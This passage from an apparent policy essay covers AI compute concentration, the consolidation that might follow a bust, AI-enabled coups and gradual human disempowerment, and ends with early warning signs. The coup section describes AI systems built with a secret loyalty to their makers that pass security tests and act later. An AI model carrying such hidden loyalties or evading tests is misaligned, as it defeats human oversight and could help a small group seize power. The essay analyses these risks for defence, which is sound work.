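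Differences in how quickly countries can build data centres may upset any such forecast. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy modelled the returns on a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and found that delay reduces returns more than expensive electricity or the loss of typical tax breaks. A typical large project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second to fifth among the ten for profitability. Companies also consider factors other than profitability when choosing a country. Still, a year's delay is plausible where the grid is short of power or a governor has declared a moratorium.

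### What a bust would do to ownership

Both forecasts assume that investment continues. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that a crash like those that hit the American railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

US railways went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, according to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. Electricity companies consolidated after a crash in 1932, as did telecommunications companies after 2000. The same could happen in AI if demand fell and lowered rental prices. Specialist clouds that had borrowed to buy chips would struggle to repay their loans, and the most likely buyers would be the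 large cloud companies, which the AI Now Institute expects to outlast short-term losses.

Kshirsagar adds that an AI bust might leave less for newcomers to use than earlier busts did. Railway track stayed useful for decades, and much of the fibre-optic cable from the 1990s is still in service, so later businesses could use them cheaply. He estimates that AI chips stay useful for only one to three years. If so, a bankrupt data centre full of two-year-old chips would be nearly worthless to anyone who wanted to compete with the largest companies.

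That estimate of chips' lives is probably too short for much of the work they do. Old chips can run small models long after they stop being competitive for training large ones. A failed data centre also leaves a building and a power connection. The cost of delay in Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's model suggests a ready connection can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A newcomer could buy the data centre and install new chips, although the connection would be worth much less while demand was low.

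Only a severe bust would make ownership highly concentrated by the usual measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The five hyperscalers would have to buy about three-fifths of everyone else's chips, each in proportion to its present holdings, before the index passed the American threshold of 1,800. Many of those chips belong to Chinese companies, which American companies could hardly take over. Smaller purchases could still hurt developers by removing the specialist clouds they might otherwise turn to.

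The hyperscalers are also less secure than they were. Ahamed notes that investors long took comfort in large technology companies paying for much of the boom out of profits. Capital spending now takes most of those profits, so a hyperscaler might have to sell sites rather than buy them. The railway comparison therefore supports the idea that weak owners fail and strong ones grow, but does not show which owners are strong. Such consolidation is also slow. The one Kshirsagar describes took about thirty years after the crash of 1873.

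### An argument about the long term

Railway owners needed workers, passengers and farmers with grain to ship. The most serious long-term worry about AI is that its controllers might need hardly anyone. The argument has four premises:

1. AI will replace much of the work that people do.
2. Whoever directs compute will direct that work.
3. Rulers and companies will then need fewer people's cooperation.
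4. The checks that now restrain them will not adjust in time.

Two different fears depend on these premises. One is that a small group will deliberately seize power. The other is that most people will lose influence without anyone planning it, as companies and governments each find it cheaper to rely on machines.

### Replacing human work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the present economy, in which people do most of the producing and consuming. Payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of American GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do others. A calculator did the arithmetic, for example, but someone still had to decide what to calculate. If AI can do both, people may have few tasks left to move to.

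Companies would have other reasons to prefer AI, since they can copy a trained system for the price of the computing and pay no social contributions for it. Expectations could also speed up the change, because employers have little reason to train people for work that a machine may soon do.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that competition will remove slow organisations, because those that keep people in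 charge will lose to those that don't.

Some organisations face much more competition than others, though. A software company can lose its customers within a year, while a court or a public hospital has no competitor that could put it out of business. AI developers can reorganise their own research in months. The slow pace of change in many organisations is therefore a good reason to doubt that the whole economy will soon stop needing people, but a weaker reason to dismiss a seizure of power, which might require only an army or one AI company to change quickly.

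### Directing the work that AI does

If AI does the work, the size of an organisation's workforce depends on how many copies of a model it can run, and therefore on its compute. But the owner of the chips doesn't necessarily direct their work. Anthropic directs most of the work on the chips it rents until a lease ends, and a government can overrule both renter and owner if the law allows it, as happened when Anthropic had to withdraw two models. Over a few weeks, a renter or a government therefore usually has more say over AI's work than the chips' owner does.

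Open-weight models also weaken the premise, because no single company controls what AI can do if anyone can download a model nearly as good as the leader's. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and Epoch AI describes models from DeepSeek and similar developers as not far behind the best in quality.

Free models spread skill more evenly than they spread the capacity to run many copies. If two organisations download the same model and one has a million H100e while the other has a thousand, the first can run a thousand times as many copies. More efficient methods help both without changing that ratio. A small cluster would be enough for a task that one very skilled worker could do. Designing weapons or administering a country might take millions of copies, so the amount of computing power would matter much more.

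### Seizure of power by a few

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, explain how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of state or a military commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- The leaders of an AI project give its systems a secret loyalty to themselves. The systems pass security tests and act later, for instance once an army is using them.
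- A few officials or executives keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than people at planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons, and use it to gain power until they can stage a coup.

All three remove a very old obstacle. A coup normally needs many people, any of whom may refuse to take part or warn the authorities. If n people must cooperate and each independently refuses or talks with probability p, then:

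chance that nobody does = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person has a 1 percent chance of defecting, a plot that needs a thousand people has about one chance in 23,000 of holding together, while a plot that needs ten has a 90 percent chance. Large coups succeed more often than this calculation suggests, because real plotters don't decide independently. Soldiers, for example, often go along with whichever side they expect to win. Small plots still have the advantage, partly because a plotter who needs ten people can choose them much more carefully than one who needs a thousand.

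Owning a data centre matters less in these scenarios than training the models or deciding who may use them. Building secret loyalties into a model requires access to its training, which a company that only rents out data centres does not normally have. Exclusive access depends most on compute, because the group needs both a better model and enough chips to run many copies of it. Heads of state and the leaders of frontier developers, including developers that rent their compute, would be best placed to try.

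Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, so this forecast rests on reasoning about how ordinary coups fail and what future AI might be able to do. Other powerful groups would also have AI, so ten people commanding an army of machines might still face another army, a foreign government or a rival developer with systems nearly as good. The danger is therefore greatest if one group gets far ahead of the others or takes control before they notice.

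### Loss of influence without a plotter

Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of control that can happen without a conspiracy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss as unintentional and caused by many agents rather than one.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, soldiers and officials. States built schools in part because they needed skilled workers and motivated troops. Human police can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing, a government would lose less by ignoring the public. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to write laws and explain them.

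The main historical evidence for these forecasts is the rentier state, a country whose government is funded largely by oil or similar income and so depends little on taxing its people. Such governments can often buy the loyalty of the army and the wealthy, and tend to be less responsive to everyone else. But Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when the revenues began. The comparison suggests a tendency that strong institutions can resist, at least while people still run them.

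People could lose influence while getting richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. If the economy grew tenfold while labour's share of income fell from 60 to 12 percent, workers as a group would earn twice as much as before. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer meet even their basic needs, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. A data centre that reserves the electricity capacity needed for new homes is a small and reversible case of this competition.

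Gradual disempowerment does not require concentrated compute. A thousand equal companies, each replacing staff with AI to keep up with the others, could produce it as well as five could, and perhaps faster. A few owners with comfortable profits would be under less pressure to replace people, though they would also have no competitor to stop them from doing so. Breaking up the largest computing fleets would be a reasonable defence against a coup, but it might do nothing to prevent gradual disempowerment.

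### Whether existing checks adjust

Both fears depend on the assumption that people will not stop the process while they still can. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include feedback that worsens disempowerment but leave out feedback that slows it. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on AI. The same technology could also have different effects under different political systems. European countries have stronger job protection than the United States, and the Chinese government controls its companies more tightly. Jedlička expects more conflict as a result, which could change the outcome without making it peaceful.

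The public will probably react, as Jedlička says, but by his own account the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and strikes work because employers need the strikers. If AI could do their jobs, a strike would do the employer almost no harm. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance to make protest easier to prevent. Voting does not depend on employers needing the voters. The residents who defeated data centre proposals in November 2026 won because they outnumbered the other side. Much therefore depends on whether people use their votes to keep other protections before their economic leverage declines.

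Regulation can also be too slow. In *Too little, too late*, Baer and Wheeler argue that competition authorities who act only after the damage is done cannot keep up with technology markets. The history of the US railways supports this. A historian of the transcontinental lines told the journalist Derek Thompson that the companies created modern political lobbying and won over much of Congress. Congress passed a law to regulate them in 1887, but according to Kshirsagar, the law took almost two more decades to become effective.

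Railways were harder to regulate than their critics hoped, but regulators eventually succeeded. Farmers could wait twenty years for fair freight rates because they kept their land and votes and were still needed. Concentrated control of AI computing is much more alarming only if people would lose the means to correct it while they waited. Kulveit and colleagues think they would, because companies could use economic power to gain political influence, then use that influence to gain more economic power. This has happened before without becoming permanent, so their prediction that it would be permanent with AI depends heavily on AI replacing people almost everywhere, including in the police and the army.

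### For and against dispersing compute

Concentrated control of AI may make a coup easier, so Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers share their most advanced systems with several independent groups, and that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. Kshirsagar wants public computing and rules on compatibility to support open-weight models, so that more businesses share in the gains. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want to spread data centres among democracies, because authoritarian governments could use AI for repression and would be more likely to hide accidents. In their own model, however, the most profitable place to build is the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy.

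Dispersing control also has dangers. Grey and Segerie (2025) warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI could let one motivated person do what used to take a team of experts, such as designing a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. The more people who have a dangerous capability, the more likely it is that one of them will use it. Governments would also have to instruct more companies, and more competitors could increase the pressure to skip safety tests.

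These objections apply more to some kinds of dispersal than to others. If twenty large organisations in several countries owned the chips that five own now, no terrorist would gain a cluster, and inspectors could still visit all of them. Publishing a model that can design a weapon is much riskier, because small-scale misuse may need only a few chips and publication is nearly impossible to reverse. A policy could therefore spread large-scale compute among a larger number of accountable organisations while keeping the most dangerous models closed.

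That policy would still leave the holders of closed models with considerable power, and it would work only until someone released an equivalent. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that anyone can hold capabilities back for long. They would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand misuse. Resilience helps whether few or many people control compute, but it would do more against a lone attacker than against a government that used its own AI against the public.

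### Early signs

The forecasts differ in how much evidence they have and how soon anyone could check them.

| Forecast | Support so far | Early sign in its favour | Early sign against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers use most AI compute | A few years of growth rates | Their share passes 30 percent by the end of 2027 | They grow no faster than the world's total |
| The United States keeps almost 70 percent of AI capacity | Announced projects and assumptions about China | Large American sites open on schedule | Power shortages or moratoriums send projects abroad |
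| A bust concentrates ownership | Comparisons with three older industries | Hyperscalers buy the sites of failed specialists | Newcomers buy them, or a hyperscaler has to sell |
| A small group seizes power | Reasoning about why coups fail | An army adopts AI that answers to one office | Several suppliers and independent tests for hidden loyalties |
| People gradually lose influence | Reasoning about incentives, and rentier states | Labour's share of income falls for years, and taxes on wages with it | Labour's share stays near 60 percent although AI is in wide use |

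Some signs would fit either gradual disempowerment or preparations for a coup. If a government replaced half its officials with AI, it might be saving money, or its leader might be removing people who could refuse an order. To tell which, investigators would need to know who can change the systems' instructions and whether the systems refuse illegal ones. The change would look more like gradual disempowerment if dozens of agencies bought different systems that obeyed the law, and would be much closer to preparations for a coup if the government used a single system that one office could reprogram in secret.

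A fall in labour's share of income would also be hard to attribute to AI, because trade, taxes and weaker unions can cause one too. The evidence for AI's role would be stronger if the fall were largest in the industries and countries that used AI most. Statistical agencies publish figures on wages and taxes every year, but no public statistics would show whether AI models had secret loyalties. Only tests of the models themselves could uncover those.
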